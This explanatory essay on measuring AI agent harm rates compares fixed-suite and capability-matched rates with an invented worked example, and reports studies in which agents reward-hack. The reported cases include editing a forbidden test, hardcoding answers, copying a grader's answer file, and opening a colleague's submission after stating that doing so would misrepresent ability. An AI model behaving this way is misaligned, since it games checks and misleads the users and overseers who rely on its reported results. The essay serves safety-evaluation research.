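# Which harm rate should support an AI agent safety claim: the rate at each model's own difficulty limit or the rate on a fixed set of tasks

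## What a harm rate says about an agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to finish a task. A harm rate is the share of an agent's test runs in which it takes an unsafe action, such as deleting someone else's files. Developers publish harm rates to support claims that their agents are safe. How well a rate supports such a claim depends on the test tasks, especially on how hard they were for the agent.

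An agent asked to make failing tests pass can do so by repairing the software or by editing the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a run in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 edited a test while working on scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. The researchers had altered the test so that no correct code could pass it. They had also instructed the agent not to change the tests and to stop if it found a flawed one. The agent reversed the faulty line, added a comment explaining why the line could not hold in Python, and carried on. The comment was correct, and the edit was a breach only because the researchers had forbidden changes to the tests.

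Agents call tools, move money, delete records and send messages on a user's behalf. An action is unsafe if it breaks a stated or obvious limit. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) describes the harm as an action that uses more authority than the user gave the agent. The same command to delete a customer record may be the assigned task in one office and cause serious harm in another.

Testers therefore have to watch agents act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a language model's answers about hypothetical situations poorly predict what an agent built on the same model will do. An agent has a scaffold, the software that feeds the model its inputs and turns its outputs into commands. The scaffold changes both the inputs the model receives and the effects its outputs can have.

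Editing the tests is a case of reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's checks while defeating its purpose. Researchers have measured reward hacking across difficulty levels more often than any other unsafe action. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents hard programming problems and the opportunity to cheat. Each problem came in a folder with a problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and a script to run them, and the agent could edit all four. It could cheat by changing the test files or by hardcoding, which means writing the expected answers straight into its program. For the commercial coding agents, automatic checks and a panel of language models flagged suspicious runs, and a person then reviewed the flagged runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, hardcoded answers on 3 of 145 well-posed problems, a harm rate of 2.1%.

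Deciding what to count is harder than calculating the rate. On another 30 of those problems, Claude Code wrote a heuristic solution, a program that handles many of the test cases without solving the problem in general. Gabor and colleagues call such solutions misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking. A stricter tester who counted them would report a rate of almost 23%. Claude Code also hardcoded on three of nine ambiguous problems, where the tests reject some answers that the problem statement allows. Nine problems are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but a jump from 2% to a third is hard to attribute to chance. The agent was the same throughout, but an honest solution was less likely to pass on the ambiguous problems.

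### What ability does to the number

Most readers want a harm rate to measure a model's propensity, meaning how readily it takes an unsafe action available to it under stated conditions. Propensity is different from capability, which is what a model can do when it tries. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that knows how to instruct someone in building a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. The definition of propensity includes the conditions because they can change the result a lot. Zhong and colleagues cut the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 on one set of impossible problems from 92% to 1% by rewording the instructions.

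A harm rate mixes capability and propensity, and ability can push it down for two opposite reasons.

A weak model may look safe because it cannot carry out the harm. An agent that never finds the test file will not edit it, even if it is inclined to. Scoring can make this worse by ignoring failed attempts. *ImpossibleBench* measures the cheating rate as the share of impossible tasks that the agent passes, so an agent that tries to cheat and fails gets the same score as one that declines to cheat. Attempts to cheat do sometimes fail. In *EvilGenie*, at least two of Claude Code's three hardcoding runs on the well-posed problems failed even the tests that the agent could see.

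One remedy is to pair each harmful task with a harmless one that calls for similar work. *SEAM* (2026) does this for computer-use agents, which operate a machine through its screen. The open-weight general models in that study often carried out the harm, and they completed more than nine in ten of the harmless tasks. Proprietary models did the harm far less often, but they also left much of the harmless work undone. Only one of them, GPT-6.1 Sol at a low reasoning setting, combined a low harm rate with a high completion rate. For the rest, a low harm rate could reflect caution about the hazard, or it could partly reflect a lower completion rate on tasks of any kind.

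A strong model may look safe because it can solve its assigned problems without cheating. If it can write the correct program in a few minutes, it gains nothing by editing the tests, so its clean record on such problems is mostly evidence of skill. Gabor and colleagues found that reward hacking generally fell as models solved more of the problems they were given. Because the set of problems was fixed, they could not rule out that cheating had only moved to harder tasks.

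Most tasks in *EvilGenie* can be solved honestly, and models that solve more of them tend to cheat less. No model can solve the tasks in *ImpossibleBench* honestly, and Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more on them, although newer Claude models cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Skill still helps a model get around the tests when the task itself is impossible. The benchmarks also differ in their models and instructions, so the contrast illustrates the two distortions but doesn't prove them.

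The worry predates both benchmarks. At the start of 2024, contributors to an online forum on AI safety sorted the existing propensity tests by how much their results depended on capability. Their clearest example of a test that depended heavily on it was truthfulness, because to give true answers a model has to know the truth as well as honestly report what it believes. Developers were using truthfulness tests to report on honesty, so a new model that knew more but was no more honest than the last would score better, and readers would credit it with a better character.

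The effect of capability on harmlessness was less clear. If a model becomes more capable while its benevolence stays constant, its harmful plans become more effective, but it also gets better at hiding them, so its harmlessness score could rise or fall. The forum analysis concluded that anyone comparing propensities across models of different ability must first work out how those propensities depend on capability and adjust for it. Its writers considered their sorting of the tests largely speculative and released the piece unfinished.

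Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) later made a sharper version of this complaint in the paper *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. They argue that the usual propensity scores change with the mix of situations in a benchmark, and that the scores often conflate propensity with capability when those situations vary in difficulty.

### Which question the percentage answers

The same problem arises when comparing hospitals. A hospital can have lower death rates for both severe and mild cases but a higher overall death rate, because it treats more severe cases. Suppose a city hospital treats 800 severe cases and 200 mild ones in a year, and 80 of the severe patients and two of the mild ones die, for an overall death rate of 8.2%. A suburban hospital treats 200 severe cases and 800 mild ones, and 30 of the severe patients and 16 of the mild ones die, for an overall rate of 4.6%.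 The city hospital has the lower death rate for severe cases (10% versus 15%) and for mild ones (1% versus 2%). If both hospitals treated equal numbers of severe and mild cases, with the same death rates for each, the city's overall rate would be 5.5% and the suburb's 8.5%.

All of these figures are correct. A health authority estimating next year's deaths at each hospital needs the raw rates, while a patient choosing between the two needs the rates for people in a similar condition. In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate, including the population and conditions it refers to. The hospitals' raw and adjusted death rates have different estimands, so they can rank the two hospitals in opposite orders without contradicting each other.

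In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) applies the idea to agents' success rates. Two leading entries on SWE-bench, a collection of software repair tasks, scored 79.2% and 78.8%. Those scores show which entry solved more of the 500 tasks. Comparing the entries with every software project counted equally would require reweighting the same runs. Huang also points out that a score belongs to a whole configuration, which includes the model, scaffold, tools, instructions and budget. A claim about the model alone needs further evidence, such as results for the same model in several scaffolds.

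For harm rates, the tasks take the place of the patients. Giving every agent the same tasks removes the unfairness in the raw hospital comparison, but it does not settle which tasks to give. If two hospitals receive the same thousand patients with sprained ankles, the comparison is fair but doesn't help someone who needs heart surgery. If each hospital were judged on the cases that stretch it most, the two would no longer be treating the same patients. The analogy is also limited because a difficult task may give an agent something to gain from cheating, while a difficult patient does not usually tempt a hospital to falsify the chart.

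### Model cards and safety cases

Harm rates reach the public mainly through model cards. A model card, or system card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report what it tested and what it found. *EvalCards* (2025) describes the original template, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, as having room for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. Developers have each filled this gap in their own way. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found investigations of reward hacking in Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half of 100 model cards.

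A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. They criticize how AI developers have adopted the practice. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in test flights is only one part of the argument. On that view, a harm rate is only evidence for one claim within a safety case. Because the case concerns a given use in a given setting, a rate from unlike tasks needs a further argument to connect it to that use.

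That connecting argument is easily lost. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, defines its reward-hacking figure as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tracker's list of new models gives only a label and a percentage under the model's name, such as 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In a press article, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) used the headline to repeat a report's claim that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are "far less likely to cheat while carrying out complex tasks". This wording goes further than the tracker's list because it presents the likelihood as a trait of the models and omits the particular tasks tested.

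A harm rate depends on the test as well as the model. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) points out that a model, an instrument and a protocol together produce a benchmark result at a particular time, so the result is not an intrinsic property of the model. Task difficulty is part of the instrument, and it affects each model differently, because a task at the edge of one model's ability may be routine for another. Readers understandably treat the rate as a property of the model, since they are choosing a model and not a set of test scenarios. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) observes that people often treat benchmark scores as summaries of a model's capabilities and safety, and that the scores then shape decisions about which models to adopt.

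Should a developer's claim that an agent is safe rest on the agent's harm rate on a fixed set of tasks given to every model, or on its harm rate at the limit of what it can do honestly? If the two rates rank two models in opposite orders, which rate should a buyer, a regulator or the writer of a safety case rely on?

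## Two harm rates and how they can disagree

Both rates come from the same two curves. The honest success curve s_m(d) gives the share of model m's runs at task difficulty d that solve the task without an unsafe action. The harm curve h_m(d) gives the share of its runs at that difficulty that contain an unsafe action. The two shares can add up to less than 100%, because an agent can also fail without taking an unsafe action.

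Difficulty has to be measured the same way for every model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation organization METR, measures it by how long a task takes a skilled person. For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts success from task length, then finds the length at which predicted success is 50% or 80%. Its reviewers check runs for reward hacks before settling the scores, so this length is close to the agent's own frontier, the difficulty at which its success rate without reward hacking falls to a stated level.

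The choice of level matters. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the task length at which an agent's predicted success rate equals p:

T × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

T is the task length at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time, and β is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates both separately for each agent. Two agents with the same T can have very different 80% lengths, because the 80% length is a quarter of T when β = 1 and a sixteenth of T when β = 0.5.

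Each point on either curve is also an average over tasks whose results may differ widely. METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A harm rate at that difficulty would average over the same three groups.

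### Three rates from one harm curve

The fixed-suite harm rate averages the harm curve over the tasks in the suite:

F_m = Σ w(d) × h_m(d)

Here w(d) is the share of the suite's tasks with difficulty d. It has no subscript m because every model gets the same tasks. Recalculating the hospital death rates for equal numbers of severe and mild cases was an example of direct standardization, which Das Gupta (1993), in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, describes as a traditional technique in demography. In a fixed suite, the choice of tasks sets the standard mix of difficulties.

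The capability-matched harm rate is the height of the harm curve at a single point, the model's own frontier:

M_m(p) = h_m(d*), where d* is the difficulty at which s_m(d*) = p

The harm rate at each model's own difficulty limit is measured on tasks where every model has the same chance of honest success, so the tasks can differ between models. The fixed-suite rate uses the same tasks for every model, so that chance can vary.

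The deployment harm rate averages the harm curve over the tasks that users bring:

D_m = Σ q_m(d) × h_m(d)

The weights q_m(d) have a subscript for the model m because people may give harder work to a stronger agent. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler calculation of this kind for chatbots, which multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. In the paper's data, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 95.1% of hateful or toxic requests, and these made up 0.14% of real queries. The model would therefore fail to refuse a hateful or toxic request in about seven of every 100,000 queries. The paper's weights reflect the type of request, and q_m(d) extends the idea to task difficulty.

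*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a test that finds no harm can limit the harm rate in deployment only with an assumption linking the test prompts to the prompts users send. If 520 independent test prompts produce no harm, the harm rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. The harm rate in deployment could still be arbitrarily high, because the harmful prompts could be ones that the test almost never samples and users almost always send. A difficulty curve is one candidate for the linking assumption.

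### An invented example

Model A is weak and model B is strong. Both models and all their numbers are invented. Their curves are:

s_m(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(d − c_m))

h_m(d) = a_m × (1 − s_m(d))

The success curve is standard in educational testing. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use a version with an extra parameter for steepness. The constant c_m is the difficulty at which the model succeeds honestly half the time. It is 0 for model A and 3 for model B.

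A run counts as an honest success only if it contains no unsafe action, so every unsafe run is among the remaining runs, whose share is 1 − s_m(d). The constant a_m is the fraction of those remaining runs that contain an unsafe action, and it stands for propensity in the example. It is 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B, so when a run is not an honest success, B is twice as likely as A to have done something unsafe.

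If a_m could vary with difficulty, the harm formula would hold for any real agent, because it would only restate the definitions. The invented assumption is that a_m is the same at every difficulty, so harm rises with difficulty only because honest success falls.

| Difficulty d | A: honest success | A: harm | B: honest success | B: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 5.0% | 95.3% | 0.9% |
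| 1 | 26.9% | 7.3% | 88.1% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 8.8% | 73.1% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 9.5% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 9.8% | 26.9% | 14.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 9.9% | 11.9% | 17.6% |

Suppose a tester's suite has equal numbers of tasks at difficulties 0, 1 and 2. A's fixed-suite rate is the average of 5.0%, 7.3% and 8.8%, which is 7.0%. B's is 2.9%, so B looks less than half as dangerous as A on this suite.

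If each model is instead tested at the difficulty where it succeeds honestly half the time, A has a harm rate of 5% (at difficulty 0) and B has a harm rate of 10% (at difficulty 3). B now looks twice as dangerous. Testing at 80% honest success lowers the rates to 2% and 4% but doesn't change the ratio, because under these formulas the harm rate at honest success rate p is always a_m × (1 − p).

Deployment rates depend on which tasks users bring. If both models' users bring tasks at difficulties 0, 1 and 2, the deployment rates equal the fixed-suite rates and B is the safer product. If B's users move on to difficulties 3, 4 and 5 while A's users keep bringing the same tasks, B's rate rises to 14.1% and A's stays at 7.0%. B's rate exceeds A's once about 37% of B's use has shifted to the harder tasks.

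On the tasks at B's frontier, A would do something unsafe in 9.5% of runs, nearly as often as B, and would solve fewer than one in twenty of the tasks honestly. A's matched rate of 5% applies to much easier tasks, so B's 10% does not mean that A would be a safer choice for those at B's frontier.

The tester also could not have found the 14.1% from the suite alone. It can be calculated from B's results at difficulties 0, 1 and 2 only because the example fixes the shape of both curves in advance. With a real agent, the tester would have to assume that shape, which is the linking assumption Kaur asks for, and check it by running harder tasks.

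### Splitting the fixed-suite gap

B's fixed-suite rate is 4.1 percentage points below A's, even though B has the higher propensity, because B's greater ability lowers the rate by more than its higher propensity raises it. A method from demography can measure each effect.

Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer, published the method in 1955 to explain differences between two groups' rates, such as their death rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) set out its simplest form in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*. The analyst sorts each group into categories and splits the gap between the groups' overall rates into two parts. One part comes from the groups' different shares in each category, and the other from their different rates within each category. To calculate the first part, the analyst multiplies each category's difference in shares by the average of the two groups' rates, then adds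 up the results. The analyst calculates the second part the same way, using the difference in rates and the average share.

For A and B, the categories are runs that end in honest success, which contribute no harm, and all other runs. On the suite, the other runs make up 70.4% of A's total and 14.5% of B's. The harm rate among these other runs is 10% for A and 20% for B.

- Propensity part: the harm rates differ by 10 points, and the average share is 42.5%, so this part is +4.2 points.
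- Difficulty part: the shares differ by −55.9 points, and the average harm rate is 15%, so this part is −8.4 points.

B's greater tendency to act unsafely raises its rate by 4.2 points, but the same tasks are easier for B, which lowers its rate by 8.4 points. The two effects total −4.1 points, allowing for rounding.

If the analyst sorted runs by task difficulty instead, both models would have the same share of runs in each category, because they were tested on the same tasks. The method would then attribute the whole gap to differences in harm rates within categories, which would hide the effect of ability.

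The size of each part depends on which change comes first, so Kitagawa's formula averages the two orders to avoid using either model as the baseline. Raising A's propensity to B's level first doubles A's rate from 7.0% to 14.1%, a rise of 7.0 points, and giving it B's ability then cuts the rate by 11.2 points to 2.9%. In the opposite order, B's ability first lowers A's rate by 5.6 points to 1.5%, and B's propensity then adds only 1.5 points, because higher propensity does less damage in a model that seldom fails.

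Other conventions are possible. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists several for a related method that economists use, in which the reference can be either group, their simple average or a weighted mixture. Kitagawa's three-part version keeps the interaction between the two factors separate. With A as the baseline, it gives +7.0 points for propensity, −5.6 for difficulty and −5.6 for the interaction. For A and B, the propensity part is positive under all of these choices but ranges from 1.5 to 7.0 points, so its sign is much better supported than its size.

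The split is also only arithmetic, so it doesn't establish what would happen if a developer made B less able or less inclined to cheat. Training that changes either one could easily change the other.

### When the rankings must agree

A model's three harm rates can differ only if harm varies with difficulty. If it didn't, models would rank the same on all three. Claude Code hardcoded more often on the ambiguous problems in *EvilGenie*, which is one sign that harm does vary with difficulty.

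Under the formulas of the example, the matched rates always rank two models by a_m. The fixed-suite rate is a_m multiplied by the share of runs that do not end in honest success. The two rankings therefore have to agree in these cases:

- The models have the same honest success rate on the suite, so only propensity separates them.
- The more able model also has the lower propensity, so both factors favor it.
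- The suite is so hard that neither model solves anything honestly, and each fixed-suite rate equals a_m. The impossible tasks in *ImpossibleBench* come close to this case.

The rankings reverse when the stronger model has the higher propensity, but by a smaller factor than its advantage in ability. A fails to solve the suite's tasks honestly 4.85 times as often as B does. B's propensity is only twice A's, so B has the lower harm rate on the suite, and this would remain true until B's propensity reached 4.85 times A's.

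The suite's difficulty can also reverse the order. The two harm curves cross at a difficulty of about 2.9, where each model's harm rate is about 9.5%. B ranks as safer on a suite containing only easier tasks, and A ranks as safer on one containing only harder tasks. If both models took tasks at difficulties 3, 4 and 5, A's harm rate would be 9.8% and B's would be 14.1%. Two testers could therefore publish opposite rankings if their suites differed in difficulty, even if each gave both models the same tasks and ran the tests correctly.

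Real harm curves will not follow these formulas exactly, but a weaker assumption still gives a guarantee in one direction. Suppose that neither model's harm rate falls as tasks get harder, and that every task in the suite lies between the two models' frontiers. These tasks are below the stronger model's frontier and beyond the weaker model's, so the stronger model's harm rate on them is no higher than its matched rate, and the weaker model's is no lower than its own matched rate. If the stronger model has the lower matched rate, it must also have the lower fixed-suite rate.

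The converse does not hold, because a stronger model with the lower fixed-suite rate can still have the higher matched rate, as B does. But on these assumptions, if the stronger model has the higher rate on such a suite, it cannot have the lower matched rate.

The assumption that harm never falls as tasks get harder can fail when the unsafe action itself takes skill, because the agent may be unable to carry out that action on a very hard task. Its harm rate then falls on the hardest tasks, which can reverse the distortion, making the weaker model look safer on the fixed suite and worse at its own difficulty limit.

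### Leaderboards and difficulty distributions

Two papers from 2026 work out much of the theory for success scores. Neither is about harm, so applying their theory to harm rates is an extension.

A leaderboard's raw score estimates success on the benchmark's own mix of tasks, but a buyer may care about a different mix. Huang estimates success on that mix by direct standardization, which multiplies the agent's success rate in each group of tasks by the group's weight in the target mix and adds up the results. This works only if every agent being compared has runs in every group in the target mix. Otherwise, Huang labels the comparison unsupported.

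Two SWE-bench entries scored 79.2% and 78.8%. Giving every software project equal weight changes the estimates to 76.8% and 78.0%. This reverses their order, but both estimates are uncertain by seven or eight points in either direction, so the data do not establish which entry is better. Of the 45 possible pairs among the top ten entries, Huang found that 39 were likewise too close or too uncertain to call, five had a stable winner, and only one had a winner that depended on the choice of target. After Huang corrected for making 45 comparisons, no pair had a clear winner.

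Huang also calculates how far the weights must move before a lead disappears, a quantity called the sign-flip radius. If an agent leads in every group, the radius is infinite, because no reweighting of those groups can put it behind. On the invented suite, B's harm rate is lower than A's by 4.1, 4.9 and 3.4 points at the three difficulties, so its lead would count as perfectly robust. The tasks that reverse the order are harder than the suite's hardest group. There are no runs on them to reweight, so any claim about them would correctly count as unsupported under Huang's procedure.

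Statistical noise is likely to be at least as much of a problem for harm rates because the events are rarer, so a reversal between two small samples may be due to chance. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 4,670 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. The same calculation gives about 430 independent runs per model for the difference between 7.0% and 2.9%, and nearly the same number for the difference between 5% and 10%.

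How much uncertainty to report also depends on what is being estimated. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The margin of error is larger for the wider population because the benchmark's questions are only a sample from it. A fixed-suite harm rate can likewise describe either the suite's own tasks or the wider population of similar tasks. Even that wider population does not include the harder tasks at a stronger model's difficulty limit, because it contains only tasks like those in the suite.

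Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, describe a benchmark as a distribution over difficulty in which every question has equal weight. A model's score is the average of its success curve over that distribution, which is the fixed-suite formula with success in place of harm. They estimate each question's difficulty from the results of many models, using a success curve of the same form as the one for A and B.

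Their main theorem limits how much a change of difficulty mix can alter the gap between two models. The limit is the distance between the benchmark's difficulty distribution and the target's, multiplied by the steepest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty. The distance is how far weight must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If the gap is larger than this limit, the models' ranking cannot reverse.

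The proof doesn't require the curves to be success curves, so the theorem also applies to harm. The gap between A's and B's harm curves changes by at most about 4.6 points per unit of difficulty. B leads by 4.1 points on the suite, so it is guaranteed to stay ahead on any target mix within about 0.9 units of the suite. Tasks at difficulties 3, 4 and 5 are three units away, so the gap could change by nearly 14 points. It actually changes by 8.5, which is enough to put A ahead.

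Sun and colleagues compared 25 benchmarks with an even spread of difficulty. In ten, the average question would have to move by at least a tenth of the full difficulty range to make the spread even. They recommend an even spread only as a neutral default for testers who have no target. A safety claim about a stated use has a target, and a benchmark with an even spread could still match it badly.

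A suite can also have gaps in difficulty. In SWE-bench-Mini, a set of 50 software tasks, the widest gap covers about 15% of the difficulty range. Sun and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a benchmark cannot detect an improvement confined to such a gap, however many times it is run. The same reasoning applies to a rise in harm. If an agent's frontier fell inside the gap, there would be no tasks on which to measure its matched rate.

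These results are hard to carry over to the matched rate, mainly because both papers compare models on a shared target. Huang requires runs from every agent in every group of tasks, and the theorem of Sun and colleagues concerns one target distribution for both models. A matched comparison gives each model a different target, so a lead that holds for every shared mix near the suite can still disappear at the models' own frontiers. The harm curves for A and B cross when plotted against task difficulty, but when they are plotted against distance from each model's own frontier, B's curve is twice as high as A's at every point.

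## Why unsafe actions become more common on harder tasks

Models A and B did more harm on harder tasks because their harm rates came from invented formulas that rise with difficulty. Real agents may do the same because honest work takes more effort on a harder task, while a shortcut may take as little effort as before. Thaman (2026) argues in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that reward hacking appears when a shortcut is simpler than the honest solution, given how the agent searches for solutions.

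In one of Thaman's tasks, an agent must find the IDs of the records in a 50 MB service log that meet certain conditions. An honest agent parses, filters and deduplicates the log, which takes about eight tool calls. In one run, OpenAI's o3 used two calls to list the task folder, find a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader, and copy the IDs into its output. When Thaman removed the file, the same agent solved the task honestly, so it had cheated on a task it was able to do.

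A rough rule can organize the evidence. Agent m takes the shortcut when

H_m(d) > K_m(d) + r_m

H_m(d) is the effort that honest work takes the agent at difficulty d, and K_m(d) is the effort of finding and carrying out the shortcut. The agent's reluctance, r_m, is the extra effort it will spend to avoid the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut takes two tool calls and the agent will make up to 15 extra calls to avoid it. The agent will work honestly on a task that needs 12 calls and cheat on one that needs 23. Real agents vary from run to run, so their rate of cheating would rise gradually instead of jumping at a threshold.

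Hard tasks are longer, and honest attempts at them fail more often. If an attempt takes 10 calls and succeeds half the time, each success takes 20 calls on average. If it succeeds one time in ten, each success takes 100. Greater ability lowers H_m. K_m also depends partly on ability, because a skilled agent finds shortcuts faster. The part of the rule closest to propensity is r_m.

An agent that starts honestly and tries something else after repeated failures would roughly follow the rule, even without weighing its options in advance. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a manager who was assessing its abilities, and a checking program rejected its first seven designs. The agent then looked for a colleague's submission. It wrote that using the file would misrepresent its abilities and that it should not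 look, but it opened the file with its next command. A single run cannot show that the failures caused the cheating, and the paper lists task difficulty among the factors still worth investigating.

### The same shortcuts with harder work

Thaman tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on four families of multi-step tasks, such as building a data pipeline or speeding up a program. Each step has a standard variant and a hard variant with two to ten times as much data, tighter time and memory limits, and more hidden checks. Thaman kept the available shortcuts the same in both. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard variants and 23 on the hard ones.

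Every model cheated more often on the hard variants. Part of the rise could come from run length alone, since a longer run gives an agent more chances to do something unsafe. The last column of the table uses Thaman's figures to estimate the rate each model would reach if its runs grew from 12 tool calls to 23 and its risk per call stayed the same.

| Model | Standard | Hard | Hard rate expected from length alone |
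|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% | 13.2% |
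| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

For the seven models that already cheated fairly often, run length alone predicts the cheating rate on the hard variants to within three percentage points. Their results are compatible with the idea that harder work makes a shortcut more tempting, but don't require it. The six models that rarely or never cheated on the standard variants are better evidence for that idea, because their cheating rates rose by more than run length predicts. The estimate is crude because the medians of 12 and 23 describe only successful honest runs.

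Thaman ran only ten instances of each task family per model, plus 35 chains of linked tasks, and cautions that the increases for models with rates near zero are not individually statistically significant. The claim rests on the rate rising in all 13 models, which would be very unlikely by chance if the models were independent. The exact percentages are less reliable. For some models, Thaman reports rates as low as 0.4% within a single task family. Measuring a rate that low takes more than 200 runs, which is hard to reconcile with ten instances of six steps each.

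The hard variants may also give an agent slightly more to exploit, because they contain additional decoys, which Thaman elsewhere lists as exploitable material. The hard variants change the data, the time limits and the checks together, so the experiment cannot show which change made unsafe actions more common.

The models' order barely changes between the two tiers, with only DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash swapping places. Two pairs that tied on the standard variants also no longer tie: the two Claude 4.5 models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 and DeepSeek-V3. One likely reason for the stable order is that the models had similar ability on these tasks, with overall success rates between 76% and 89%. The ranking therefore mostly reflects propensity to cheat. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 both succeeded about 88% of the time, but o3 cheated in 11.8% of standard runs and Opus in none.

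The hard tier is also a fixed set of tasks, so the results do not show how often each model would cheat at its own difficulty limit. The hard tier could be as easy for a much stronger model as the standard tier was for these models. Thaman concludes that to provide meaningful assurance of safety, tests have to get harder as models improve.

The chains of linked tasks suggest that an agent's uncertainty matters as well as the amount of work. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then leveled off. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see. Agents can test their own work on the earlier steps, and Thaman attributes the jump to the loss of that check. Under the rule, the expected effort needed to succeed is higher when an agent cannot tell whether its honest work will pass, even if the step is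 no longer than the one before.

### Changing one cost at a time

Games make it easier to adjust a single factor. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text games so that software could detect every use of them. Their test bed, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, gives the agent a game to win and access to a file system. A hidden file contains the solution, and the agent can read the game's source code, which has a bug that makes winning easier.

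For the difficulty experiment, Roth and colleagues ran five models on three games, each at five levels, with ten runs for every combination. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They raised the number of disks from three to seven. In the 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, they shuffled the board more thoroughly at each level. In the word game Wordle, they cut the number of guesses from six to two.

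In the Tower of Hanoi, the number of moves a player can save by cheating grows quickly as disks are added. Three disks take at least seven legal moves, and seven disks take at least 127. The planted bug lets the player put larger disks on smaller ones, which cuts the minimum to five moves for three disks and 13 for seven. Cheating therefore saves two moves with three disks and 114 with seven.

The rate of cheating rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games. Ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely for any single combination, since an agent that cheats in five of them could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. The evidence for the trend is that it recurs across models and games.

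Wordle also helps separate temptation from length, because its harder levels have fewer turns. If cheating depended only on the number of chances in a run, fewer turns should not make it more common. Roth and colleagues illustrate the effect of difficulty by comparing games in which the same model had six guesses and two. In the two-guess game, the model read the source code and noticed that the program fills in the missing letters of a short guess from the secret word. It planned to use that bug, then found the file containing the answer and opened it.

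A further experiment held Wordle's difficulty constant and made cheating harder. At the easiest of six levels, the instructions gave the location of the solution file. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and stored deep among other folders, with the key elsewhere. Across 30 runs per model at each level, cheating fell as the file became harder to reach. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 cheated every time when told the location and never when they had to look for it. The added difficulty may explain only part of that drop, since an agent could take being told the location as permission to read the file.

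Thaman made shortcuts harder to take in another way, by moving the grader's files out of the agents' reach, checking intermediate steps and tightening the format of accepted answers. Cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs while task success stayed at about 83%, so most of the agents' success evidently had not depended on the shortcuts.

Part of the effort of taking a shortcut is finding it, which an agent has to do only once. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier ones. The agents often played several games before they first cheated, then cheated in almost every game that followed. The cost rule would predict this pattern, though an agent might also simply repeat what it did before.

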